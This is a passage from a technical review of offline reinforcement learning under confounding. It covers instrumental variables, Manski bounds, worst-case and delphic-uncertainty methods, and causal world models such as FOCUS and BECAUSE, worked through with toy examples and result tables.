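Now suppose the demonstrator ignores the sign in bad wind, but in good wind the sign makes it take the short route on 50% of trips instead of 90%. The share of short trips falls from 50% to 30% and success falls from 80% to 74%. The formula now gives −0.06 / −0.2 = +0.3, which makes the short route look 30 points better. That is the true effect on the trips that the sign changed, which all had good wind, but it is the wrong figure for an agent that can't observe the wind. An instrument therefore identifies the average effect only with a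 further assumption, for example that the effect is the same in every case or that the instrument changes behaviour equally across values of the confounder. The estimates are also very noisy if the instrument barely changes behaviour, because the denominator is close to zero.

### Borrowing evidence from other environments

One dataset may contain a good instrument and another good proxies, while the policy will run in a third environment. Liao and colleagues developed a framework for this case. It starts from a causal graph with extra nodes that mark where the environments may differ. Suppose a set of recorded variables w separates those differences from the outcome once the learner sets the action. A causal effect from source environment i then carries over to the target environment, marked with a star:

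$$P^*(y|do(a),w) = P^{(i)}(y|do(a),w)$$

For example, suppose two hospitals have patients of different ages, but a drug has the same effect in both hospitals on patients of the same age. The learner can then estimate the drug's average effect at the new hospital by averaging the first hospital's effects for each age, weighted by the new hospital's mix of ages. This no longer works if the new hospital gives a different dose.

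Liao and colleagues estimate the effects within each source using instruments, proxies and negative controls. A negative control is a variable that cannot affect the outcome or that the action cannot affect, so its association with that outcome or action is a sign of confounding. These techniques give equations for bridge functions, which the method solves approximately from the data. It constructs a set of plausible solutions and selects the policy with the best worst-case value over that set. One version, CAT-CCB, handles single decisions. Another, CAT-CMDP, handles sequences of decisions but assumes linear functions and normally distributed noise in the transitions.

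The bound on the suboptimality gap has terms for approximation error, sampling error, coverage and the shift between environments. For single decisions with linear functions, the bound shrinks as $N^{-1/2}$ with N samples, so quadrupling the data halves it. The pessimism accounts for uncertainty from limited data, but not for the possibility that the causal graph is wrong. If a supposed instrument affects the outcome directly, a larger dataset will narrow the estimated uncertainty around a wrong answer.

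### Adding experience of the learner's own

If the learner can run even a few trials, it can combine them with the log. Gasse and colleagues do this with a model that contains a hidden variable. The model uses the same transition and observation probabilities for both datasets, but actions in the log may depend on the hidden variable, while actions in the learner's own trials may depend only on what the learner has observed. They prove that the model can recover the correct interventional transition if its hidden variable has at least as many possible values as the real hidden state.

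The log also limits what the model can conclude from a few unlucky trials. In the earlier door example, the light is red 60% of the time, and button A works on red and button B on green. Someone who can see the light presses A 90% of the time on red and 40% of the time on green. They press A in 70% of all cases and open the door with it in 54% of all cases. The log does not show whether A would have worked in the other 30%, so its true success rate lies between 54% and 84%. The same reasoning gives 24% to 94% for B.

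Suppose a colour-blind learner then presses each button ten times and opens the door five times with each. From these trials alone, it would estimate a 50% success rate for both buttons. But 50% is below A's lower limit, so the learner raises its estimate for A to 54% and correctly prefers A.

Gasse and colleagues tested the method on this door and on a standard problem in which an agent must work out which of two doors hides a tiger. With 512 logged samples, their model needed fewer trials to learn accurate transitions than a model trained on the trials alone, or one trained on the log and the trials together as if there were no confounding. Both problems are very small, and learning a model with hidden variables is much harder in large ones. The guarantee that the log helps assumes unlimited logged episodes.

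### What the log leaves open

Without trials, proxies or other help, only the limits remain. The literature calls them Manski bounds, after the economist Charles Manski. Let p be the logged success rate of action a. The action's true success rate then satisfies:

$$P(a)\,p \;\le\; P(\text{success}|do(a)) \;\le\; P(a)\,p + 1 - P(a)$$

At the lower limit, a would have failed every time the demonstrator chose something else, and at the upper limit it would have succeeded every time. Both extremes, and everything in between, are consistent with the same log. In the illustrative corridor, where the demonstrator took each route on half the trips, the bounds are:

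| Route | Logged success | Lower bound | Upper bound | True success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 90% | 45% | 95% | 50% |
| Long | 70% | 35% | 85% | 70% |

The bounds are valid, since both true rates lie inside them. But a planner that chooses the route with the better worst case takes the short one, because its lower bound is 45%, compared with 35% for the other route. It then succeeds on 50% of trips instead of 70%, the same result as if it had relied on the log. In the clinic, the bounds are 0% to 80% for treatment A and 30% to 50% for treatment B, so the same rule chooses B, which is again wrong.

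As in the two examples, Manski bounds for a single decision can never prove that one action is better than another. Action a's lower bound is at most P(a), and the upper bound of any other action b is at least 1 − P(b), which is no smaller than P(a), so the intervals always overlap or touch. Choosing by the worst case means picking the action that the demonstrator most often took with success. This is sensible if the demonstrator's choices also suit the learner, but it fails when those choices depended on information that the learner lacks.

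The bounds usually widen as sequences get longer. For three windy corridors in a row, Gasse and colleagues' version, which allows the confounder to persist from one step to the next, gives a range of 9% to 97% for taking the short route every time.

An assumption about the demonstrator can narrow the range. Pace and colleagues measure the strength of confounding by Γ, the largest ratio between the probabilities of taking the same action under two values of the confounder. If Γ were known, the success rate would have to lie between these limits, in addition to the Manski bounds:

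$$\frac{p}{p+\Gamma(1-p)} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\Gamma p}{\Gamma p+1-p}$$

With Γ = 1.5, the lower bound on the short route's success rate is 86% and the upper bound on the long route's is 78%. These bounds rank the routes in the wrong order because 1.5 is below the demonstrator's actual ratio of 0.9/0.1 = 9. With Γ = 9, the short route's lower bound is its true rate of 50%, and the intervals overlap again. The log doesn't show which value of Γ to use.

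### Planning for the worst case

Huang and colleagues turn these bounds into a learning method called CauCRL (causal contrastive reinforcement learning). It learns a model that takes a state and two actions, a and a', and predicts what would have happened under a in the cases where the demonstrator chose a'. When the two actions are the same, the log contains the outcome. When they differ, the outcome could be anything, and assuming the worst gives a lower bound on the true probability of reaching the goal.

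With continuous actions, this bound is useless on its own, because a demonstrator almost never takes exactly the action being evaluated. So Huang and colleagues assume that similar actions in similar situations lead to similar results. They train the model to match the log when the evaluated action equals the demonstrator's, and otherwise to predict states from a collection of failures, such as falling into lava. Their smoothness assumption limits how far these predicted failures can depart from the log. CauCRL then simulates trajectories with the learned policy, drawing a new demonstrator action at each step, and learns from them which actions lead to the goal.

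They compared it with the same contrastive method trained directly on the recorded futures:

| Task | Standard method | CauCRL |
|---|---|---|
| Windy corridor | 51.3% | 91.9% |
| Maze with swamp cells | 34.7% | 100% |
| Maze with falling rocks and a four-legged robot | 62.9% | 81.5% |

In the corridor and the swamp maze, CauCRL took the safe route in every test episode. A planner that strictly followed the worst-case bound would have chosen the wrong route in CauCRL's corridor, as it did in the illustrative corridor. Only about 5% of the logged trips turned towards the long route, so the bound guarantees that route at most about 5% success. It guarantees roughly 50% on the short route, where the demonstrator moved forward in about 90% of the steps at each of six exposed positions. CauCRL's learned model must therefore have been less pessimistic about the turn than the bound requires. Its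 success comes from the examples of failure and the way the model generalizes from them, in addition to the causal bound.

The method also used data beyond a log of expert trips. Its examples of failure come from a different, less skilled policy. In the maze with falling rocks, Huang and colleagues also trained the model on crossings they forced by overriding the demonstrator's decision to wait. Those crossings are interventional data, which a hospital with only its records would not have.

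Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, apply the bounds to Q directly, without a dynamics model. Their lower bound on the best achievable value is:

$$\underline{Q}(s,a) = P(a|s)\Big(\tilde{R}(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'}\underline{Q}(s',a')\,\big|\,s,a\big]\Big) + \big(1-P(a|s)\big)\Big(r_{\min} + \gamma \min_{s'}\max_{a'}\underline{Q}(s',a')\Big)$$

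The part multiplied by P(a|s) is the ordinary Bellman equation with the logged average reward $\tilde{R}$ and logged transitions. The other part assumes the lowest possible reward and the worst possible next state. In training, each logged step updates the estimate for every action. The action the demonstrator took gets the ordinary target, and all the others get the worst-case target.

They tested this algorithm, Causal-DQN, on twelve Atari games. The demonstrator saw the whole screen, but the learner saw only part of it. In Pong, for example, the learner couldn't locate the opponent. On a scale where a random player scores 0 and the demonstrator scores 1, Causal-DQN averaged 1.04. A standard deep Q-network (DQN) trained on demonstrations from the same player scored 0.10, and a DQN that played the masked games itself scored 0.13. Causal-DQN beat the demonstrator in seven games. Li and colleagues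 suggest that the demonstrator may have relied on misleading visual details that the mask removed.

The gap is very large, but it doesn't show how much confounding contributed. A standard DQN trained only on someone else's play can also fail because it overestimates actions that the demonstrator rarely took. The worst-case target lowers the value of those actions with or without a hidden confounder. The main comparison includes neither a pessimistic method without the causal bound nor a learner that copies the demonstrator, so it can't separate the two explanations. The DQN that played the games itself was still early in training, because the comparison stopped at one million steps and its scores usually started to rise only after three million. Causal-DQN also received new demonstrations throughout training, while an offline learner has a fixed log.

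The same reasoning also gives an upper bound if we assume the highest possible reward and the best next state instead of the worst. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* uses this bound to guide later online learning. The agent gets a bonus for moving to states with a higher upper bound. The bonus takes a form that provably leaves the best policy unchanged, though a poor bound can slow learning. This protection against a poor bound depends on the online phase, in which the agent can find out that a state is worse than its upper bound suggests.

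### Measuring disagreement between possible worlds

Pace and colleagues take a less extreme approach. Instead of assuming the worst, they train several models that each explain the log with a different hidden variable, and penalize actions on which the models disagree. They call a model a compatible world if it reproduces the distribution of the logged trajectories. The uncertainty about an action's value then has three parts:

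$$\mathrm{Var}(Q) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_w\big[\text{randomness of outcomes in } w\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_w\big[\text{uncertainty from limited data in } w\big]}_{\text{epistemic}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_w\big(\text{average } Q \text{ in } w\big)}_{\text{delphic}}$$

Here w is a compatible world. The last part, delphic uncertainty, is due to confounding. Each model infers the hidden variable from a whole trajectory, then uses that variable to predict the logged actions and returns. The algorithm modifies conservative Q-learning (CQL), an existing pessimistic method, by subtracting λ times the variance between the models from the target value.

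The penalty helps only if the disagreement is greater for the action that the log overrates. In the illustrative corridor, the Manski bounds for both routes are 50 points wide, so if the compatible worlds were spread evenly over them, both routes would get the same penalty. The learner would still choose the short route, because its average success rate would be 70%, compared with 60% for the long one. In practice, the method also trains only a limited selection of worlds, and the true one may not be among them, so unlike the worst-case bound, it gives no guarantee about the policy's true value.

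It nevertheless outperformed standard offline methods in the sepsis simulation, and by more when confounding was stronger. The estimated uncertainty was highest for vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), the only treatment whose effect depended on the hidden variable, diabetes.

Pace and colleagues also used records of more than 33,000 stays in intensive care, and hid up to 14 recorded variables from the learner. The scores are estimates of how well each policy would avoid circulatory failure:

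| Hidden from the learner | Γ | CQL | With the delphic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 14 variables | about 200 | 59.3 | 62.2 |
| Neurological diagnosis | 29.1 | 59.6 | 65.7 |
| Age | 48.2 | 64.4 | 66.5 |
| Surgical status | 3.2 | 67.4 | 66.8 |
| Nothing | 1 | 68.2 | 67.6 |

The penalty helped most when the hidden variables strongly influenced treatment, and made little difference otherwise. It recovered only part of the loss. With all 14 variables hidden, the score was still about five points below what the same method achieved with full information.

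No patients received treatment under these policies. The researchers computed the scores from the same records, using the hidden variables to correct for confounding. This correction does not account for factors the hospital never recorded, and Pace and colleagues acknowledge that the records lack important information that influenced the doctors' decisions, such as patients' medical history.

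## How can a dynamics model learn which variables cause which?

Causal structure learning is a remedy for spurious correlation among recorded variables. It tries to identify which current variables influence each variable at the next time step, and removes the other inputs from the model. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Causal Structured World Models* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) does this for offline data with a method called FOCUS.

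Their example is a car whose speed depends on the gas and brake pedals but not on the windscreen wipers. In a log from rainy days, the wipers tend to be on when the car slows down. An ordinary dynamics model, which uses every input, may therefore predict that turning on the wipers will slow the car.

### The brake and the wipers

Suppose a log contains 1,000 moments of driving. The brake lowers the speed by 10 km/h and the wipers have no effect, but the driver nearly always uses both or neither:

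| Brake | Wipers | Cases | Change in speed (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | 495 | −10 |
| Off | Off | 495 | 0 |
| On | Off | 5 | −10 |
| Off | On | 5 | 0 |

A linear model predicts the change with one weight for the brake and one for the wipers. Without the ten exceptions, weights of −10 and 0 would fit the log perfectly, but so would 0 and −10, or −5 and −5. Training often penalizes large weights, which resolves the ambiguity by splitting the effect between the two inputs.

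Some of this sharing remains even with the exceptions. If we add a penalty of five times the sum of the squared weights to the total squared error, the best weights are about −7.5 for the brake and −2.5 for the wipers. The average error over the log is only 0.05 km/h, because the two weights add up to almost the right total whenever the driver uses both.

The error matters when a new policy uses the wipers and brake separately. If braking slightly reduces reward and the planner needs a small drop in speed, it will turn on the wipers because the model predicts that they will slow the car by 2.5 km/h, but the speed won't change. A mask prevents this by multiplying the wiper input by zero. The brake's weight is then −9.9, and the model correctly predicts that the wipers don't affect speed.

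More varied data would also help. With 100 exceptions of each kind, the unmasked model's weight on the wipers would shrink to about −0.2. A mask is therefore most useful when the log has enough exceptions to identify the real cause but too few for ordinary training to learn it accurately.

### Testing for conditional independence

FOCUS chooses the mask by testing for conditional independence. X and Y are conditionally independent given Z if, once we know Z, Y gives no further information about X. In the driving log, the car slowed by 9.9 km/h on average when the wipers were on and by 0.1 km/h when they were off. But among cases with the same brake setting, the wipers made no difference. The change in speed is therefore conditionally independent of the wipers given the brake, but it still depends on the brake given the wipers.

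If the brake and wipers always matched in the data, each would be redundant given the other. The tests would find no evidence for either, and the mask could delete the brake along with the wipers. Like ordinary training, the tests need some data in which the two differ.

With continuous variables, we usually can't compare cases with the same Z, because each value appears only once. A test has to assume that similar values of Z have similar effects. FOCUS uses the kernel-based conditional independence (KCI) test, which subtracts from X and Y the parts that Z predicts and checks whether the remainders are related. As He, Pogodin and colleagues (2025) show in *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice*, conditional independence is equivalent to:

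$$\mathbb{E}\Big[w(Z)\,\big(f(X)-\mathbb{E}[f(X)|Z]\big)\,\big(g(Y)-\mathbb{E}[g(Y)|Z]\big)\Big]=0$$

for all functions f, g and w with finite variance. Kernels allow the test to cover a large class of smooth functions at once, so it can detect relationships that are not linear. The result is a p-value, the probability of finding a relationship at least this strong if X and Y were conditionally independent. A small p-value is evidence that they are not.

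KCI has a reputation for reporting dependence too often. He et al. trace these false positives to errors in estimating the parts that Z predicts. If the test underestimates how much the brake explains, some of the brake's effect stays in the remainder and can look like an effect of the wipers.

Conditional independence tests also have a theoretical limit, which Shah and Peters proved in 2020. If a test keeps its false-alarm rate below a chosen level for every continuous distribution, it cannot detect any real dependence more often than that level. To see why, suppose the thirtieth decimal place of Z influences both X and Y. X and Y are independent given Z, but almost any test would miss Z's influence and report a dependence.

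In FOCUS, missing a dependence is worse than detecting a false one, because it removes a real cause from the model. A false detection only leaves in an unnecessary input, which an ordinary model would also include.

### From tests to a policy

FOCUS first tests every pair of a current variable (a part of the state or action) and a next-state variable. In the paper's toy driving task, the state has six variables and the action is a steering angle, which makes 42 pairs. Each pair leaves 11 other variables, which form 2,048 possible sets to condition on. The PC algorithm, the standard causal discovery method that FOCUS extends, must search among these sets.

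The future cannot cause the past, so every causal arrow must run from a current variable to a next-state variable, and each such pair needs only one test. Zhu and colleagues go through the possible arrangements of three variables and conclude that the test should condition on all the other current variables and on none of the other next-state variables.

FOCUS conditions on the current variables because they include common causes and the real causes of the next state, such as the brake. It leaves out next-state variables because they can be joint effects, and conditioning on a joint effect can create a false association. For instance, two coin tosses are independent, but if we know whether the coins match, seeing one reveals the other. Leaving out next-state variables may lead FOCUS to treat an indirect influence as a direct one, but this does little harm because the influence is real.

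The next step is to choose a threshold p* that separates small p-values from large ones. FOCUS sorts all the p-values and uses:

$$p^* = \arg\max_{p_i}\left(\frac{p_{i+1}}{i+1}-\frac{p_i}{i}\right)$$

Suppose the sorted p-values are 0.001, 0.002, 0.004, 0.30, 0.55 and 0.95. The largest gap is between 0.55 and 0.95, so cutting there would keep five links. Dividing by rank gives less weight to gaps among large p-values, so the formula's maximum is at 0.004, which keeps three links. This rule assumes that a clear gap separates causal from non-causal pairs, and it does not control the rate of false alarms.

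The links form a matrix of ones and zeros, with a one wherever the p-value is at or below the threshold. FOCUS makes a copy of the network for each next-state variable, multiplies the inputs by that variable's column of the matrix, and trains the copy to predict that variable. It then runs MOPO with this masked model instead of the usual one. FOCUS keeps MOPO's uncertainty penalty, so it uses the mask to guard against spurious correlations and the penalty to stay pessimistic where the data has poor coverage.

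### What FOCUS achieved in experiments

Zhu and colleagues designed the driving task, so they knew its true causal links. FOCUS classified 99.3% of the possible links correctly. Its accuracy fell to 62% when a linear test replaced KCI, and to 65% when the tests conditioned on all other variables, including those in the next state. LNCM, an online causal method they adapted to offline data, reached 52% because it gave almost every link a probability of about one half.

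They then compared returns on this task and on Inverted Pendulum, a balancing task from the MuJoCo physics simulator. The "random" data came from random policies, the "medium" data from one partly trained policy, and the "replay" data from the whole training history of that policy:

| Task and data | FOCUS | MOPO | LNCM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, random | 68.1 ± 20.9 | −30.3 ± 49.9 | 9.9 ± 42.5 |
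| Driving, medium | −58.9 ± 41.3 | −50.1 ± 34.2 | −5.4 ± 32.5 |
| Driving, replay | 86.2 ± 18.2 | 46.2 ± 28.1 | 11.4 ± 24.0 |
| Pendulum, random | 23.5 ± 17.9 | 8.5 ± 6.2 | 13.3 ± 0.9 |
| Pendulum, medium | 24.9 ± 14.1 | 2.5 ± 0.08 | 3.1 ± 0.7 |
| Pendulum, replay | 49.2 ± 19.0 | 43.4 ± 7.7 | 16.3 ± 6.4 |

MOPO is the most informative comparison because it is the same algorithm without the mask. FOCUS had the higher average on five of the six datasets, although the difference on the pendulum's replay data is small compared with the spread. Replay data are the most varied, so they contain more of the exceptions that an ordinary model needs. On mixtures of medium and replay data, FOCUS needed a smaller share of replay data than MOPO to do well.

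All three methods failed on the medium driving data, which followed a single path to the destination. This is a coverage problem, because even a correct mask cannot provide information about parts of the track that the car never visited.

The FOCUS experiments cover only two small tasks, partly because each recorded step in MuJoCo combines many short simulation steps, during which an influence can spread from one variable to nearly all the others. The correct mask then keeps every input, and FOCUS becomes ordinary MOPO. Inverted Pendulum is an exception because its links remain sparse. How useful a mask is therefore depends on the physics and on how often the log records the state. The paper also gives an error bound that grows with the number of spurious inputs, but the bound assumes the true structure is already known.

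### CDL, Denoised MDP and IFactor

CDL, a method from Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction*, conditions on the same variables as FOCUS but measures dependence differently. It compares predictions of next-state variable j with and without current variable i, and keeps the link if the conditional mutual information exceeds a threshold:

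$$\text{CMI}_{ij}=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(s'_j\,|\,s,a)}{p(s'_j\,|\,s_{-i},a)}\right]$$

Here $s_{-i}$ is the state without variable i. Because the score is an average over the data, a strong cause can score low. In the driving log, the brake setting can be inferred from the wipers 99% of the time, so the brake's score cannot exceed about 0.056, even though the brake fully determines the change in speed. A threshold of 0.1 would remove the brake.

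CDL uses the links to sort state variables into those that actions can change, those that influence the results of actions, and the rest, which the planner can ignore. In a simulated robot task with 552 possible links, it classified 90.2% correctly and got about 54 wrong. When the researchers changed object positions to values absent from training, ordinary models lost 60% to 90% of their accuracy in some environments, while CDL's stayed about the same. In the robot task, however, CDL collected its own data to find transitions where the full model predicted better than the masked one, which an offline learner cannot do.

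FOCUS and CDL both start with a list of meaningful variables, which a camera image does not provide. *Denoised MDPs* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2022) learns compact variables from images and discards information that the agent cannot control or that does not affect reward. If the goal is to let sunlight into a room, the model should track the curtain but can ignore the weather, a bird that the curtain scares away and a distant plane, because opening the curtain is best regardless of them. Among models that fit the data, the method favors the one that keeps the least information.

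This works if the discarded parts do not influence the part the model keeps, and if any uncontrollable part simply adds to the reward. For example, a model of sailing has to keep the wind because it moves the boat, even though the sailor cannot control it. *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* (2024) describes the method's later results in tasks with visual distractions as moderate and more variable.

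*Learning World Models with Identifiable Factorization*, by Liu, Huang and colleagues, introduces IFactor, which learns four groups of variables, divided by whether they are controllable and whether they are relevant to reward. It chooses actions using both reward-relevant groups, including the one the agent can't control. Liu and colleagues present this as a correction to Denoised MDP, since a driver must respond to other cars without controlling them directly. The disagreement is partly about definitions, because Denoised MDP treats anything that actions influence indirectly as controllable, so it would also keep cars that react to the driver.

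The larger difference is that IFactor allows the groups to influence one another and comes with a proof that each group is identifiable as a block, though the variables inside a block may remain mixed.

| Method | Input | What it separates out | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOCUS | Listed variables | Inputs that do not affect a given next-state variable | No hidden common causes, sparse links |
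| CDL | Listed variables | The same, plus variables that play no part in the effects of actions | Fully recorded state, no effects within a single time step |
| Denoised MDP | Images | Uncontrollable or reward-irrelevant information | Discarded parts do not influence the rest |
| IFactor | Images | Four blocks, by control and reward | Observations and future rewards together determine the hidden variables |

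### Newer methods

In *Towards Causal Model-Based Policy Optimization*, Caron, Mavroudis and Hicks (2025) apply the same idea to the reward as well as the next state. In their example, a lever opens a door, and a light shows when the door is open. The reward depends on the door, but the light also predicts it. In a small simulation of this structure, a standard model-based agent scored 18.6 during normal operation and 17.0 when the light stayed off. When the researchers reversed the relationship between the light and the door, the agent's score fell to 1.3, while an agent without a model scored 9.6. The model-based agent did worse because both its policy and its reward model relied on the light. The causal agent scored about 19 both in normal operation and with the light off. The demonstration is clear, but the problem has only two state variables.

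*CausalGDP* (2026) replaces the yes-or-no mask with values between 0 and 1. This avoids a hard cutoff for uncertain links but gives weaker protection. If the mask multiplies the wiper input by 0.1, a network can cancel the reduction by making the corresponding weight ten times larger.

*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) gives conditions under which a latent world model trained on images recovers the true state up to a linear transformation. On a robot-arm task, the model did so with broadly sampled data but not with data from a goal-directed policy, which visited only a narrow range of states. Logged data often come from such policies.

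Even successfully recovered variables may be unsuitable for masking. *DSReg* (2026) points out that each learned variable can still be a mixture of several real ones. If one learned variable combined the brake and the wipers, a mask could only keep or remove both. Recovering the state also does not determine what actions do. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (2026) notes that results about representations usually do not identify the transitions under different actions.

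### When a common cause is missing

Tests such as those in FOCUS rely on causal sufficiency, the assumption that the log includes every common cause of the variables under study. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) calls this the standard assumption in causal discovery and adopts it to set aside the difficulties of unobserved confounders. FOCUS makes the same assumption by treating the environment as a Markov decision process, which has no hidden variables. The journal version of FOCUS, *Offline model-based reinforcement learning with causal structured world models* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2025), attributes spurious relations to the preferences of the policy that collected the data. A test can correct for those preferences only if the log includes the variables they were based on.

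Suppose that wet roads slow the car by 4 km/h, that the wipers are on exactly when it rains, and that rain is missing from the log. Among cases with the brake off, the car now slows by 4 km/h when the wipers are on and does not slow when they are off. The test correctly detects a dependence, but FOCUS treats it as a causal link and keeps the wipers. On a dry day, the planner could then turn on the wipers to try to slow the car.

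Caron and colleagues state the general result that an unrecorded variable influencing both a current variable and the next state creates a dependence between them that conditioning on the recorded variables cannot remove. More data make this false link look more certain. The original wiper example therefore works only if the log records the rain, or if rain affects the speed entirely through recorded variables such as the brake.

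The mask can also remove a real cause. This happens if a hidden confounder biases the data against a useful drug by just enough to cancel its benefit, because the test then detects no dependence. Exact cancellation is unlikely, but in a limited log, approximate cancellation may be enough for the test to miss the dependence.

Even a correct mask would not solve hidden confounding. In the windy corridor, the choice of route affects the chance of success, so the mask should keep it as an input. The model still overrates the short route, because the mask only determines which inputs the model may use, and the model estimates the observational transition from those inputs.

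Hidden confounders can also add so many false links that the mask excludes nothing. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) describes this problem in settings where many agents act on intentions that the data do not record. In these settings, causal discovery from observations links every variable to every other, so the masked model is no different from an unmasked one. The paper instead constrains the world model with a causal criterion designed to identify the transitions despite the unrecorded intentions.

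In *Transferable Delay-Aware Reinforcement Learning via Implicit Causal Graph Modeling*, Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction when they review causal model-based methods. They group FOCUS and BECAUSE with methods that learn or use causal structure to generalize better. They list methods for unobserved confounding separately, including Venkatesh and Malikopoulos's, because those methods aim to identify the effects of actions.

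## How does BECAUSE learn a causal representation, and does it remove hidden confounding?

BECAUSE combines a mask like the one in FOCUS with a pessimistic planner, and adds a step meant to remove hidden confounding. The mask can reduce spurious correlations among recorded variables, and the pessimism makes the planner cautious where data coverage is poor. The added step does not remove hidden confounding, because its formula gives the observational transition rather than the interventional one that planning requires.

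### Two hidden variables

Lin and colleagues call their model an action-state confounded Markov decision process (ASC-MDP). It adds two unrecorded variables to an ordinary Markov decision process. The first, $u_\pi$, comes from the behaviour policy $\pi_\beta(a|s,u_\pi)$ and links the state to the logged action. The second, $u_c$, comes from the environment and affects how a state and action lead to the next state, so the transition function is $T(s'|s,a,u_c)$.

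In a driving log, for example, $u_\pi$ could be the driver's caution, which affects both the car's current speed and how often the driver brakes. The wetness of the road could be $u_c$, because it makes the brake less effective. The log records speed and braking, but not caution or wetness.

Lin and colleagues derive from the causal graph that the next state does not depend on $u_\pi$ once we know s, a and $u_c$. For example, if we know the speed, whether the driver braked and how wet the road is, also knowing how cautious the driver is doesn't help us predict the next speed. They can therefore leave $u_\pi$ out of the transition function.

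It also means that neither variable alone distorts the evidence about braking. A hidden confounder has to influence both the action and its result, but caution affects only the choice to brake and wetness affects only how well the brake works. The log becomes misleading if caution and wetness are related. For example, if bold drivers go out in any weather and cautious ones only when it is dry, most of the logged braking happens on dry roads, where brakes work well, so the log makes braking look more effective than it is on average.

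Caution and wetness can also become related when we condition on the recorded state. Suppose they are independent overall, but each makes cars go more slowly. Among slow cars, those on dry roads are more likely to have cautious drivers, because something other than the weather must explain their low speed. Braking is then again associated with dry roads among slow cars.

Lin and colleagues say that earlier models cover only part of this confounding. In one of these models, the confounded Markov decision process that Wang and colleagues defined for DOVI, a single hidden variable influences both the action and the next state, as the wind does in the corridor example. An ASC-MDP can also represent the wind, but only as part of both $u_\pi$ and $u_c$.

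### A transition model in three parts

The name BECAUSE stands for "bilinear causal representation". The transition function is bilinear, which means that it is linear in the features of the current state and action, and also in the features of the next state:

$$T(s'|s,a) = \phi(s,a)^{T} M\, \mu(s')$$

φ(s,a) is a list of d numerical features of the current state and action, and μ(s') is a list of d' numerical features of the next state. The core matrix M has a row for each feature in φ and a column for each feature in μ. Each entry determines how much its row's feature adds to the probability of next states with its column's feature.

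The brake and wipers from the previous section make a small example. Let φ contain four features, each 0 or 1, and let μ indicate which of two next states occurs:

| Current feature | Slower | Not slower |
|---|---|---|
| Brake on | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Brake off | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Wipers on | 0 | 0 |
| Wipers off | 0 | 0 |

If the driver brakes with the wipers on, the features for "brake on" and "wipers on" are 1 and the others are 0. Adding the rows for those two features gives a 90% chance of slowing down. With the brake off and the wipers on, the chance is 10%. The wipers make no difference because their rows contain only zeros.

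### Reading the matrix as a causal graph

Lin and colleagues treat each current feature and each next-state feature as a node in a causal graph. A non-zero entry in M is an arrow from a current feature to a next-state feature, and a zero means that there is no arrow. In the example, arrows run from the two brake features to the next speed, and the wipers have none. The graph is bipartite, which means that its nodes form two groups and every arrow runs from one group to the other. As a matrix over all the features, it is:

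$$G = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & M \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

Since no arrow runs backwards, the graph cannot contain a cycle. Causal discovery usually has to restrict its search to graphs without cycles, which makes the optimization harder. BECAUSE can skip that restriction and look for the matrix with the best balance between fit and simplicity:

$$\hat{M} = \arg\max_M \; \log p(D;\phi,\mu,M) - \lambda |M|$$

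The first term is the likelihood of the log D, and the second is a penalty for the number of non-zero entries.

FOCUS also allows arrows only from the present to the future. But FOCUS draws them between listed variables, such as the brake and the speed, while BECAUSE draws them between features that it learns. This makes the zeros harder to interpret, because different features can give exactly the same predictions with different zeros. For any invertible matrix A:

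$$\phi^{T} M \mu = (A\phi)^{T}\big(A^{-T}M\big)\mu$$

If the learned features were the average of the brake and wiper settings and half the difference between them, both features would need an arrow to the next speed, because the brake setting is the sum of the two features. The model would predict the same probabilities as before, but its graph would no longer show that the wipers are irrelevant.

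The penalty on non-zero entries favours features with fewer arrows, which may steer the method towards the simpler description, but Lin and colleagues don't prove that it does. Their theory takes the features as given, whereas IFactor comes with a proof that its blocks of variables are identifiable.

### What has to stay the same after deployment

BECAUSE assumes that the causal graph is the same in the training and deployment environments. If $u_c$ is the environment's confounder during training and $u_c'$ is the one at deployment, the assumption is:

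$$G(u_c)=G(u_c'), \qquad M(u_c)=M(u_c')$$

In Lift, one of the test tasks, a simulated robot arm has to lift a cube whose colour is correlated with its position in the training data. This correlation changes during testing. The colour has no effect on how the arm moves the cube, so the change need not affect a model with the right causal links.

The wet road example fits less well because the links stay the same and only their strengths change. Suppose braking slows the car 90% of the time on dry roads and 60% of the time on wet ones. A mask learned on dry roads would still select the right inputs on wet ones, but the predicted effect of braking would be wrong.

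As written, the assumption equates the matrices, so it covers the strengths of the links as well as which links exist. In an appendix, Lin and colleagues also equate the transition probabilities under the two confounders. This strict version conflicts with a later part of the method, which estimates a separate M for different values of $u_c$ and then averages them. The averaging would be unnecessary if M were the same for every value.

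BECAUSE also uses the same causal structure at every time step, which the paper's conclusion lists as a limitation. For example, a robot's hand moves a cube only while touching it, but a single matrix has to include a link between them at every step.

### Fitting the features and the matrix in turn

The learner knows neither the features nor the matrix at the start, so BECAUSE alternates between them:

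1. It sets every entry of M to 1, so that every current feature can affect every next-state feature.
2. It updates the neural networks for φ and μ to predict the logged transitions better with the current matrix.
3. After every k updates, it estimates M again with independence tests and applies the reweighting formula discussed below.
4. When this is finished, it trains an uncertainty score and uses it in planning.

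The features and the matrix share the same prediction error:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')\sim D}\left\|\mu(s')^{T}K_\mu^{-1}-\phi(s,a)^{T}M\right\|^2, \qquad K_\mu=\sum_{s'}\mu(s')\mu(s')^{T}$$

The matrix $K_\mu$ corrects for overlap between the next-state features. In the brake example the features don't overlap, so $K_\mu$ is the identity matrix and has no effect. The error is then the squared difference between what happened next and what the model predicted.

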